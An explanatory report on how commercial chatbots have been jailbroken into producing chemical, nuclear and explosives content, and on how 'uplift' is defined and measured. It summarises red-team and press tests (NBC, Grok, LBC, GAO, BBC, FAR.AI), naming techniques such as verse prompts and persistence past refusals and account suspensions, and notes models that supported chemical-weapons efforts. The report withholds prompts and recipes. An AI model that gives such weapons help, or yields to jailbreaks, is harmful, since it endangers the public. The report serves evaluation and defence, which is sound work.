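# Chatbots and weapons design: what they have been induced to produce, and what counts as real uplift

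## What uplift means and how it differs from information

In AI safety, uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with not using it. Governments, AI companies and researchers apply the idea mostly to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which can cause mass casualties, and sometimes to explosives and cyberattacks. Journalists and researchers have got commercial chatbots to produce text about such weapons. It is harder to tell whether that text would bring anyone closer to having a weapon, because much of it has counterparts in libraries and on the internet, and because acquiring a weapon takes more than written information.

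### Why a chatbot holds weapons knowledge at all

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Developers train the model to predict what comes next in a vast collection of text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever a prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review backed by governments, this first stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples. The text includes university chemistry, reactor physics, histories of the Manhattan Project and news reports of terrorist attacks, so the model learns patterns from material relevant to weapons even if nobody adds it deliberately. Developers filter out some dangerous material beforehand, but they could hardly remove the underlying science without ruining the model for students and engineers.

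Developers add most safeguards after a model's initial training. In a second round of training, they reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they don't, so that the model comes to refuse requests for weapons instructions. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that read requests or answers and flag or block those in a forbidden category. The February 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes classifiers that check both sides of a conversation in real time. Companies can also ban accounts.

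These safeguards control a model's output but leave the knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak (any input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should have blocked) can still draw it out. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are more vulnerable because users can remove the safeguards. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, repeats the finding of government standards scientists and others that nobody can fully secure any AI system. Weapons text from a chatbot is therefore good evidence that a safeguard failed or was missing. How much the text helps the user depends on two probabilities.

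### The definition, and an example with invented numbers

Both are probabilities of end-to-end success, which means completing every step of an effort, from plan to working weapon, and not just one step. One is the person's chance with the model. The other is the chance with the baseline alone, the baseline being whatever the person could already use without the model, such as search engines, books and other people. There are two ways to compare them:

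uplift as a difference = (chance with the model) − (chance without it)

uplift as a ratio = (chance with the model) ÷ (chance without it)

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the ratio to attacks on computer systems and calls it "efficacy uplift". A model that gives confident wrong answers could leave its user worse off, which would make the difference negative and the ratio less than one. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the word "uplift" a misnomer because some uplift studies find that access to AI does not improve people's performance.

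In a hypothetical example, a person needs to complete three steps to build a weapon. They have a 0.2 chance of planning it correctly, a 0.5 chance of making it, and a 0.01 chance of obtaining the materials. All three steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. A chatbot then raises the planning chance to 0.6 and changes nothing else. The table shows the result for this case and for two others, one where the materials are easy to get and one where they are impossible to get.

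| Chance of obtaining materials | Total without the model | Total with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.2 percentage points | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 16 percentage points | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | undefined |

The ratio is 3 in both of the first two rows because the steps that the model doesn't affect cancel out. "AI triples the chance of success" would be true of both, but the increase is two extra weapons per thousand attempts in the first row and 160 in the second. In the first case, flawless planning would raise the chance of success only to 0.005, and flawless planning and making would raise it only to 0.01, because the overall chance can't exceed the chance of getting the materials.

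This arithmetic is simplified. Better planning might lead someone to a route whose materials are easier to find, so help with the first step would also raise the third probability. But breaking an attack into steps, each with its own probability, follows standard practice in other dangerous industries. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI, partly to find the bottlenecks. It defines risk as the number of attempts, times the chance that the whole sequence succeeds, times the harm done. Uplift in the sense used here affects only the chance of success. If chatbots only encouraged more people to try, risk would rise even with zero uplift.

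A weapon's row in the table depends mostly on physics and supply. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), so a lone individual trying to build one belongs at or near the bottom. Explosives can sit much nearer the middle row. Anthropic said it narrowed its *Risk Report* to chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, which is held back by access to materials. The company added that it was still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

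### Compared with what, and for whom

The same model can have a large uplift or almost none depending on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures a model's help with biological and chemical threats against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use. The other approach is to compare a new model with whatever people can use today. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), for instance, focuses on the "marginal risk" of openly released models, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing technology.

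Suppose a person's chance of success was 0.001 with the tools of 2021, is 0.0025 with last year's chatbots, and would be 0.003 with a new one. The new model adds 0.2 percentage points over the 2021 tools and 0.05 over last year's chatbots. Last year's baseline suits a company deciding about one release, because holding back a model achieves little if rival models already give the same help. But many small additions can each pass this test and still add up to a large one. A baseline fixed at 2021 captures the total, though it shows less about what any single release changes. Baselines are also hard to keep fixed in an experiment. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues in interviews that people in a comparison group can now use an AI tool with almost no effort, which contaminates the comparison.

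Uplift depends just as much on who receives the help. A "novice" in this field is rarely a random member of the public. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a 2026 Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, the chemistry participants had passed at least one college-level chemistry course but had not finished a degree in the subject; the nuclear part had no minimum. Such people can improve a lot at planning. A chemist with a doctorate may already plan well, so the same explanations would add little, and any useful help would be with harder problems later in the work. Models may be able to give that help. Anthropic wrote in the 2026 system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5 that without safeguards the model could "significantly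 uplift well-resourced threat actors".

People disagree about whether novices or experts deserve more worry. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* offered a deliberately crude model. If one person in a million would kill millions given the opportunity, then 300 million Americans include 300 such people, while the 200,000 with biology doctorates include 0.2. On those figures, an expert's added chance of success would have to be 1,500 times a novice's for the two groups to matter equally. The person who replied accepted the head count but argued that timing matters too, because help for experts is an early indicator. Both points seem right, and they call for different measurements.

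Some writers use "uplift" more loosely. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) treats it as how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth. A criminal who does the same job in half the time has gained uplift in that sense, but the definition used here counts saved time only if it makes finishing more likely.

### Four kinds of help

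Repeating a published fact is the easiest kind of help for a chatbot to produce and for a journalist to photograph for a news story. It is often of little use, because someone who would have found the fact anyway saves only a few minutes. It is more useful to someone who did not know what to search for.

A chatbot can assemble scattered facts into a plan. Even if every fact is public, the plan may be new to the user, because choosing among conflicting sources and putting steps in a workable order takes judgment that a beginner lacks. In the worked example, this help raised the planning figure from 0.2 to 0.6. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between using a model to write a plan from scratch and using it to improve an existing plan. For at least one type of weapon, the two effects went in opposite directions, so a model that helps a beginner start a plan may do nothing for an existing one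 or may make it worse.

Unlike a printed procedure, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions when something fails. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A model that can diagnose a failure gives its user another useful try. If each independent attempt has a 0.5 chance of success, a second attempt raises the overall chance to 0.75. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, so text can convey at least some of this knowledge. How much of it a weapon requires is disputed, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company's working assumption is that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If so, a single alarming reply is a poor guide to how much help a person could get.

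Finally, a model might supply knowledge that is not public, either because a government keeps it secret or because nobody had worked it out. Models learn mainly from public text, so this knowledge would have to come from a leak in the training data or from the model's own reasoning. This kind of help is the hardest to check, because the people who could confirm a secret detail are usually not allowed to discuss it. It is also easy to overrate, because well-organized public facts can produce uplift without any secret, and a real secret produces none for someone who cannot get the materials.

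### What each kind of evidence can measure

Getting a chatbot to print weapons content shows that the model can produce the text and that the safeguards did not stop it. Such a demonstration does not measure the probability of succeeding at the task with the model or without it, because nobody attempts the task.

An expert check also shows whether the text is correct and what it leaves out, which helps in judging how much it could raise the chance of success at one step. The quality of the check depends on who does it. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, argue that AI companies may spot a new capability first but need weapons experts to judge when it becomes a concrete danger. Such experts are few, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that only three gave feedback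 on that model's help with chemical weapons. A high rating for the instructions also does not establish uplift. In the Amazon study, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 26% of nuclear ones, but only the radiological plans showed enough uplift to meet the study's threshold.

That bar was a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Someone has to set such a threshold, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down one developer for promising to act on "material uplift" without defining how much is material.

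Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers that test the model by itself. They are easy to repeat and useful for tracking progress. But they include no novice and no baseline, and Paskov and colleagues conclude that benchmarks alone predict real effects poorly.

A controlled trial comes closest to the definition, because it compares a group that has the model with a group that has only the baseline. But trials almost never measure end-to-end success. Law and ethics rule out building the weapon, so participants write plans or carry out harmless substitute tasks. In one trial that Anthropic reports, people had two days to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Those with an unsafeguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of 2.53. This is a ratio of planning scores, and the ratio of chances of success could be quite different.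 Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and if each of those would have ruined the plan in practice, the model did not raise the chance of success at all. Trials also measure people at their present skill with chatbots, while a decision about release concerns what they will manage after a few years of practice.

Records of past attempts show how often people succeeded without AI, which is the baseline for measuring uplift, and which steps stopped them. Gupta and colleagues used such records to decide what success rate should cause concern. Records from before chatbots cannot show how much a model would change people's chances of success.

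Observed misuse is the only kind of evidence that involves people who mean harm using a chatbot. It can show what they asked for, what they received and how far they got. But it has no comparison group, so when someone has used a chatbot and carried out an attack, investigators still have to work out what that person would have managed with a search engine. Murray and colleagues add that there is very little data on harm directly traceable to AI, so for now such cases are more useful for learning what kind of help people seek than for measuring how much that help contributed.

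## Reported cases of nuclear and chemical weapons content

### One jailbreak and four OpenAI models

In October 2025, NBC News reported in *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* that its journalists had used one short jailbreak to get hundreds of forbidden answers from four OpenAI models. Some explained how to make homemade explosives or napalm. Others dealt with disguising a biological weapon, causing as much suffering as possible with chemical agents, and building a nuclear bomb. NBC News left the wording of the jailbreak out of the article because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed it in several of the models.

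The success rate varied a lot between models. The table also includes GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship, on which the reporters tried the same jailbreak.

| Model | Who could use it | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Anyone, by downloading them | 97.2% (243 of 250) |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT users who preferred this older model | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT users who had reached their limit on GPT-5 | 49% |
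| GPT-5 | ChatGPT users | 0% (0 of 20) |

The reporters then asked the latest major versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok how to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all four refused.

The percentages seem to cover many kinds of harmful requests, since NBC News gives making a poison and defrauding a bank as examples. The article includes no separate rate for nuclear or chemical questions, no criteria for what counted as a success, and no number of attempts for o4-mini or GPT-5-mini.

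GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests, but this is only limited reassurance. ChatGPT switched people to GPT-5-mini once they had used up their GPT-5 messages, and GPT-5-mini's safeguards failed 49% of the time. That is a weak barrier to someone who can ask again. If each try were independent, three tries would work at least once 87% of the time. Twenty tests is also a small sample. A model that failed 14% of the time would still refuse in all 20 about 5% of the time.

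The research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including those for CBRN weapons, and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks. OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Decoder summarised in *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

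Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, is the only outside expert NBC News names as having read any of the answers. She reviewed ten from oss-120b, all about biological weapons. She thought many of the individual steps looked correct and some were technically advanced, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set. The article mentions no such review of the nuclear or chemical answers, so readers can tell very little about whether those were right.

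OpenAI replied that asking its chatbots for help with mass harm breaks its rules and can lead to a ban, that it constantly refines its models, and that it regularly invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities. NBC News had submitted its findings after one of those invitations, in August. OpenAI also said that o4-mini had passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release, which is hard to reconcile with the model's 93% failure rate against a single jailbreak.

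### Grok, from February 2025 to January 2026

Grok's refusals in the NBC test came amid a series of complaints about the model. In February 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 3, user Linus Ekenstam said it had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for chemical weapons and a list of suppliers. Another user said it had described nerve gas, then invented and named a chemical weapon of its own. The Daily Dot reported these posts in *'Turn it off'* without an assessment by a chemist. The named weapon shows why one would be useful, since a language model can easily make up a fictitious compound.

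xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Within about a week, a tester who posts under the pseudonym Eleventh Hour had asked it for help making tabun, a nerve agent, and had received a detailed answer that purported to explain the synthesis. Grok 4 also gave instructions for VX, another nerve agent, and for the opioid fentanyl, and it supplied the basics of building a nuclear bomb. It was willing to help cultivate plague but couldn't find enough information. These details come from a Mashable article that Creative Collaboration reposted as *Grok 4 passes Claude, DeepSeek in LLM rankings despite safety concerns* (2025). The tester concluded that Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails".

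None of this took a sophisticated jailbreak. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, separately complained that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons. He added that even DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that is easy to jailbreak, "at least sometimes requires jailbreak" (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*).

The press accounts don't include how many times the tester asked, and they don't name any weapons expert who read the answers. "The basics" of a nuclear bomb is also vague. It could mean an encyclopedia's explanation of fission, which wouldn't help anyone build a bomb, or something much more specific.

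It is unclear whether xAI fixed the problem. Mashable wrote that the company had updated Grok to deal with "problematic responses". But the statement that Nolan (2025) quotes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* was about other behaviour. Grok 4 had been searching the internet for its own surname, with embarrassing results, and looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions about a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

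Six months later, in January 2026, the British radio station LBC got Grok to explain how to make ricin, chlorine gas and nitrogen mustard, and how to harvest and weaponise anthrax. Grok identified some details as restricted and tried to steer the conversation elsewhere, but the process took under five minutes. The station's reporters could not get the same results from other popular chatbots. Henrys does not give the number of attempts in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*, but specialists she consulted confirmed that the ricin guidance could cause serious harm, including to a user who poisoned themselves by accident.

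The specialists disagreed about how much the answers would help. Lennie Phillips, who investigated chemical weapons use in Syria for the international body that enforces the ban on them, thought that Grok made laboratory work less mysterious. He said this would encourage people who had assumed they needed special facilities, and make them harder to catch. James Milnes, a former CBRN specialist at NATO and the UK's Ministry of Defence, pointed out that most of the knowledge had been openly available for years. In his view, the main constraints are still intent, materials and practical competence.

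These two positions are compatible. Advice about avoiding arrest can help someone even if the chemistry is widely available, but it helps little if they can't overcome the constraints Milnes listed. A third specialist, Alexander Ghionis of the University of Sussex, said that fluent and confident descriptions can raise "perceived feasibility much faster than real feasibility". If he is right, chatbots could increase attempts more than successes.

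The UK government called the findings "deeply concerning" and told xAI that it expected immediate action. xAI sent LBC an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

### Company tests and an unconfirmed claim

Developers knew about this weakness before journalists publicised it. In the months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had teams of experts test whether the model could give proliferators the information they needed to develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's wider testing drew out various harmful answers, including "content useful for planning attacks or violence", according to *What happened when WMD experts tried...* (2023), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

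Anthropic reported a related failure in February 2026. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in settings where the model operates a computer itself, and found both more susceptible to misuse in some of them. The models had at times knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways", a phrase Axios quoted in *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This differs from the cases above because a model that operates a computer can carry out parts of a task as well as describe them. However, "small ways" is Anthropic's description of its own product's failure, and it is too vague to show how much uplift the models provided.

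Security researchers reported in November 2025 that harmful requests written as verse got past the safeguards of 25 models 62% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between models, according to NDTV's *Poetic Prompts May Trick AI To Help You Build Nuclear Weapon*.

A chatbot is also claimed to have produced schematics of an atomic bomb from the Second World War. No first-hand account appears to be public, and without an identified tester, model, date or expert who reviewed the drawings, the claim should not count as a documented event. NBC News reported that chatbots gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb, and Mashable reported that they gave the basics of one, but neither described schematics of a historical weapon. If such drawings were found, someone would still have to compare them with the large public record of wartime designs to determine whether the model had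 added anything.

### What a demonstration proves

A demonstration counts as a safeguard failure only if the safeguard was meant to cover the request. For example, Anthropic's strictest protections in 2025 did not at first cover chemical weapons, so getting Claude to discuss a nerve agent was weak evidence of how well those protections worked against requests for biological weapons.

Even a clear safeguard failure is weak evidence that the content would work. Language models write wrong procedures in the same assured tone as right ones, and a reporter without the relevant training can't tell them apart. A single error can ruin a procedure even if most of its steps are right. If a hypothetical procedure has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, there is only about a 36% chance that all of them are correct. Batalis also found that steps can each be correct but belong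 to different methods.

Outsiders mostly can't check the weapons answers described in these reports, because responsible testers don't publish them. NBC News was right to hold back a jailbreak that still worked, and publishing hundreds of weapons answers would have been worse. But this leaves readers relying on the tester's description, and words like "detailed" and "step-by-step" describe how an answer looks, not whether it is correct. Having a specialist review the answers privately solves this problem, but NBC's reviewer unfortunately saw only ten out of hundreds. Social media posts are even weaker evidence. Thousands of people try to break each new model, and the ones who fail rarely post about it, so a handful of alarming screenshots can come from a model that nearly always refuses.

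Demonstrations can also understate the danger. A reporter usually stops after getting an answer, while someone who wanted a weapon would ask more questions when something went wrong. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, told NBC News that having an expert with "infinite patience" to answer questions was more useful than not having one, though he thought making a biological weapon remained a major challenge. Batalis noted that a chatbot's information about laboratory methods is also on Google, since scientists publish their methods so that others can repeat them.

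### Negligence or "safety theater"

The Grok 4 tests started an argument about blame. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" to launch the model without documenting any safety testing, and Barak called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Both work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged. One participant in an online discussion of the tests made a more limited case for negligence, writing that a model's raw capabilities matter more for safety than whether it refuses to give out a nerve gas formula, but that other labs' models do refuse, so a lab whose model doesn't is careless by comparison.

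Others disagreed, arguing that a company isn't negligent for skipping something that has no meaningful effect on the risk. They meant existential risk, the possibility that AI systems could disempower or kill everyone, which they thought depended mainly on how capable the systems are. They saw training a model not to say hideous things as "safety theater", closer to protecting a brand than to reducing that risk. The tester agreed with much of this and was more worried about how easily vulnerable people could get self-harm instructions from Grok.

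The best reply to the view that refusals are just for show was that xAI had never endorsed it. The company said that safeguards, not a lack of ability, kept Grok 4 from being misused for biological and chemical weapons. The *Grok 4 model card* (2025) cites safety training and added mitigations, and discloses that xAI did not evaluate nuclear capabilities. If the safeguards didn't work, xAI had failed at a basic task it had set itself, regardless of whether others value that task. However, xAI published the card on August 20, about five weeks after the tests, so it may describe protections that the tester never encountered.

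Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides having different risks in mind. Refusing to explain tabun could hinder a person who wants to make it, depending on how much uplift the answer would have given, but it does nothing about an AI system that escapes human control. A determined person might need only a few hours to find a jailbreak, a small part of a weapons project that takes months. Refusals probably do more to stop people who are impulsive or only half serious.

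The criticism that safeguards are just for show is more convincing for nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has a background in nuclear safety. She called the classifier that Anthropic uses to keep Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. The AI Now Institute summarises her argument in *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*.

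Her argument applies equally to the demonstrations. If a model contains no nuclear secrets, a jailbreak that gets past its nuclear safeguards mostly yields physics that was already public. This is less reassuring for chemical weapons, because their ingredients are easier to get than fissile material.

### Tests of newer models

All the models that journalists and volunteers tested in 2025 now have successors. In July 2026 FAR.AI published tests of four newer models, for which it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts under identical conditions. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find one.

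In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports finding universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one the same way would probably cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI cautions that the strong results hold only for the attacks it ran, and that the prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A well-funded group could easily afford $14,000, although that price would deter most people acting alone.

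These results nearly reverse NBC's. In 2025 Grok and Gemini refused while several OpenAI models complied, and in 2026 the OpenAI model resisted while Grok and Gemini did not. Some of the change must come from the companies' work on their safeguards between the tests. But NBC News used one jailbreak and FAR.AI used a vast range of them, and a model that resists one can easily fail against many others. The four refusals in the NBC test are therefore weaker evidence of safety than the hundreds of answers were of failure.

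New releases also do not make oss-20b and oss-120b, the most vulnerable models in NBC's test, any safer. Anyone who downloaded them can keep running them, and OpenAI cannot fix those copies.

The most recent demonstrations involve explosives. In November 2026, the GAO said its investigators had got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for building an explosive and attacking an electrical grid (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). Cawley (2026) reports in *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* that the BBC got bomb-making instructions from both chatbots and showed them to licensed explosives experts.

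## Tests in which experts checked the instructions

The GAO and BBC investigations both concern conventional attacks, but they also matter for nuclear and chemical weapons because they are the closest public checks of whether a chatbot's instructions work. A licensed specialist can build a bomb and detonate it at a controlled site, but a broadcaster can't have a nerve agent made just to test a recipe. The results are weak evidence about nuclear weapons, since even perfect instructions are useless without fissile material. They are better evidence about whether a chatbot can get a whole procedure right or only produces fragments that look right, which the earlier demonstrations left unclear.

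### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools to threaten national security and damage the economy. GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It identified the four most-used AI platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to a scenario. Investigators ran the experiment once on each platform that spring, without telling the companies.

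GAO published the results on November 18, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814). The report labels the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which chatbot produced which plan. GAO also withheld its prompts and the details that would make a plan usable.

All four platforms produced a plan. Two were for bombings, and the other two were for attacks on the grid, one by drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours. Every platform refused, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got around these safeguards each time with common techniques.

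In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, described discussing GAO's more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. The company's representatives said that about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals, and a third to redirections toward something less harmful. If the investigators sent all of those prompts within the 12 hours it took to get an attack plan, they averaged at least 25 an hour and received about 100 refusals. That takes persistence, but not necessarily any knowledge of explosives.

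The company evidently thought these figures reflected well on its safeguards. Walsh was unimpressed: "We got the nefarious information that we were after". He has a point, because an attacker needs only one usable plan, no matter how many refusals come before it.

The company's three categories also cover almost all the answers, leaving few that could be harmful, even though GAO ended up with a plan. Rounding could have hidden a few harmful answers among 300. Or the investigators may have built the plan partly from answers the company counted as benign. That would be more worrying, because a safeguard that checks each answer separately can't detect a plan whose parts each look harmless.

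### How GAO checked the plans

GAO used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to test whether the plans were viable, and the experts helped it decide which parts it could safely check. One expert was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

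GAO used experts whose job is to judge whether a bomb will work, and concluded that all four of its plans were viable. This is a much better check than most of the 2025 demonstrations had. NBC News, for example, named one outside reviewer, who read ten answers out of hundreds.

But nobody built anything. An expert who is asked whether a design would detonate assumes that someone makes it properly. The answer doesn't show whether a beginner would do so, or whether they could get the materials and avoid hurting themselves first. GAO wrote that its investigators "could have caused grave harm" if they had been malicious and had carried out the plans, but carrying out the plans is most of what end-to-end success requires.

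Four plans from four platforms is also a small sample. If investigators this persistent succeeded in only half their attempts, they would still succeed four times out of four about 6% of the time. The small sample doesn't matter much for Walsh's main conclusion, that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, since a single success is enough to prove it. It matters more for estimating how often such failures happen. He also told reporters that misuse is "a growing risk to our nation", which may be true, but one round of tests can't show whether the risk is growing.

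Random assignment kept GAO from deliberately pairing a platform with the scenario it was most likely to fail. But the platforms still cannot be compared, because each was run only once and a failure could reflect a weak safeguard, an easier scenario, or chance.

In Hassan's summary, a terrorist can log on and leave with "a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. The tests mostly support this, though GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. An investigator who has read about common ways to bypass safeguards may be much faster than an angry teenager, but slower than someone who breaks chatbots as a hobby.

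### The companies' replies

All four companies sent GAO statements. FedScoop reports that the companies generally pointed to their existing policies and procedures, and noted that models make mistakes or that the technology can't stop every harmful use. All four said their products had improved since the tests. ABC News reports that they also described continual testing and multiple layers of security, and that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them.

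Anthropic wrote that it assumes any one of its safeguards can be defeated, so it layers them. It also disputed GAO's comparison between the models. That objection is fair, for the reasons above, although GAO did not name the platforms, so its report did not make any company look better or worse than another.

The layered safeguards did not prevent the result here, although layering is sensible and other industries use it to deal with parts that sometimes fail. GAO lists suspended accounts among the safeguards its investigators circumvented, so at least some investigators continued after the platform suspended their accounts.

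The claim that newer versions are better is hard to judge from the companies' statements alone. Someone has to go back and try again.

### The BBC's working bomb

Faisal (2026) reports in *BBC Investigation* that BBC journalists used publicly available techniques to get past the safeguards of several chatbots in April 2026, around the time of GAO's tests. Versions of Grok and Gemini gave them step-by-step instructions for a pipe bomb. A licensed explosives specialist then used instructions from the chatbots to build a device and detonated it at a controlled site.

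Gareth Collett, a brigadier who once led the British army's bomb disposal work, also assessed the instructions and called them credible for a viable device, according to *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026). *AI Chatbots Gave BBC Bomb-Making Instructions* (2026) reports that the BBC has not published the techniques it used.

The explosion in the BBC's case showed that the steps worked together, at least for the person who followed them. GAO's interviews could not show this. The researcher who reviewed some of NBC's answers doubted that the steps in them would work as a set.

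The person who tested the instructions was an expert, because nobody else could do so legally and safely. But this weakens the test considerably. A specialist knows what a vague instruction must mean, may supply a missing step without noticing, and will find another way to do a dangerous one. A beginner can't do any of this. The test therefore shows only that an expert could repair any flaws in the instructions, not that they would work for someone who needed to ask a chatbot.

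To improve on this with fairly little effort, the specialist could follow the text literally and log every gap they fill and every correction they make, stopping wherever a literal reading becomes unsafe. The length of the log would roughly measure how much unstated expertise the instructions require. Another specialist could read the log and estimate which gaps a beginner would have got wrong.

The number of attempts matters too. The accounts describe one device. If the specialist had built from ten sets of instructions and nine had failed, the finding would be very different, but the headline could have been the same. One success shows that chatbots can produce working bomb instructions, but not how often they do.

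### Four months later, and two months after that

When the BBC tried the same jailbreaks four months after the first test, most of the models refused, apparently because the problem had been fixed. This supports what the companies told GAO about improving their products. In October, FAR.AI got around the safeguards again using similar public techniques, and many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini, gave its researchers information on how to build a bomb. Edward Yee of FAR.AI told the BBC that the models had answered "in quite extensive detail".

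The improvement was real but narrow. A developer that learns of a particular jailbreak can train the model to refuse it or add a filter that recognises it, but a slightly different prompt may still get through. The October result was also to be expected from FAR.AI's July tests, in which versions of both models had proved easy to jailbreak.

Google replied that the model the BBC first tested is no longer available and that its latest updates block known jailbreaking methods. The company behind Grok did not respond. Google's statement can be true even though FAR.AI succeeded in October, because the updates may have come later and are only said to block known methods. New methods may still work, so the statement is not very reassuring. Withdrawing a model also does not affect the instructions it has already given out, which remain as accurate as they were in April.

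Yee says his team's work has improved the safeguards of most leading models, but he thinks the models' abilities are advancing faster than the protections. He is not a neutral observer, because FAR.AI's business is finding such failures and he wants governments to regulate AI. Still, the BBC's retest and FAR.AI's October tests are consistent with his account.

These results don't necessarily apply to chemical or nuclear questions, because developers guard some subjects more closely than others. A model that gives instructions for pipe bombs after an hour of pressure might still refuse to give them for nerve agents, or vice versa.

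### Is assembling public information uplift?

GAO says in its summary of *Artificial Intelligence* that the chatbots' information "wasn't new", but that the platforms could turn it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Critics such as the journalist Jesse Walker reply that recipes people can already obtain are no cause for worry. The two sides disagree about whether putting public facts together makes an attack more likely to succeed.

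GAO's position holds only if the same person would need weeks or months without a chatbot, and if that delay would stop some people who would otherwise have gone through with an attack.

The evidence for the first is thin. GAO measured the hours the chatbots took, but the weeks or months are an estimate, because it had no comparison group working with only a search engine. The accuracy of that estimate probably depends on the plan, since a full attack plan draws on several subjects, while a pipe bomb recipe can be a single document. Walker's reply is therefore stronger against the BBC's result than against GAO's.

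Saved time becomes uplift if people drop out during planning because they lose interest, change their minds or get caught. The effect can be small or large depending on the weekly dropout rate, as the table shows with invented numbers. It assumes that planning takes ten weeks without a chatbot and one day with it, that nobody drops out in a single day, and that anyone who finishes planning has a 0.1 chance of completing everything else.

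| Chance of dropping out each week | Chance of lasting ten weeks | Total without a chatbot | Total with a chatbot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
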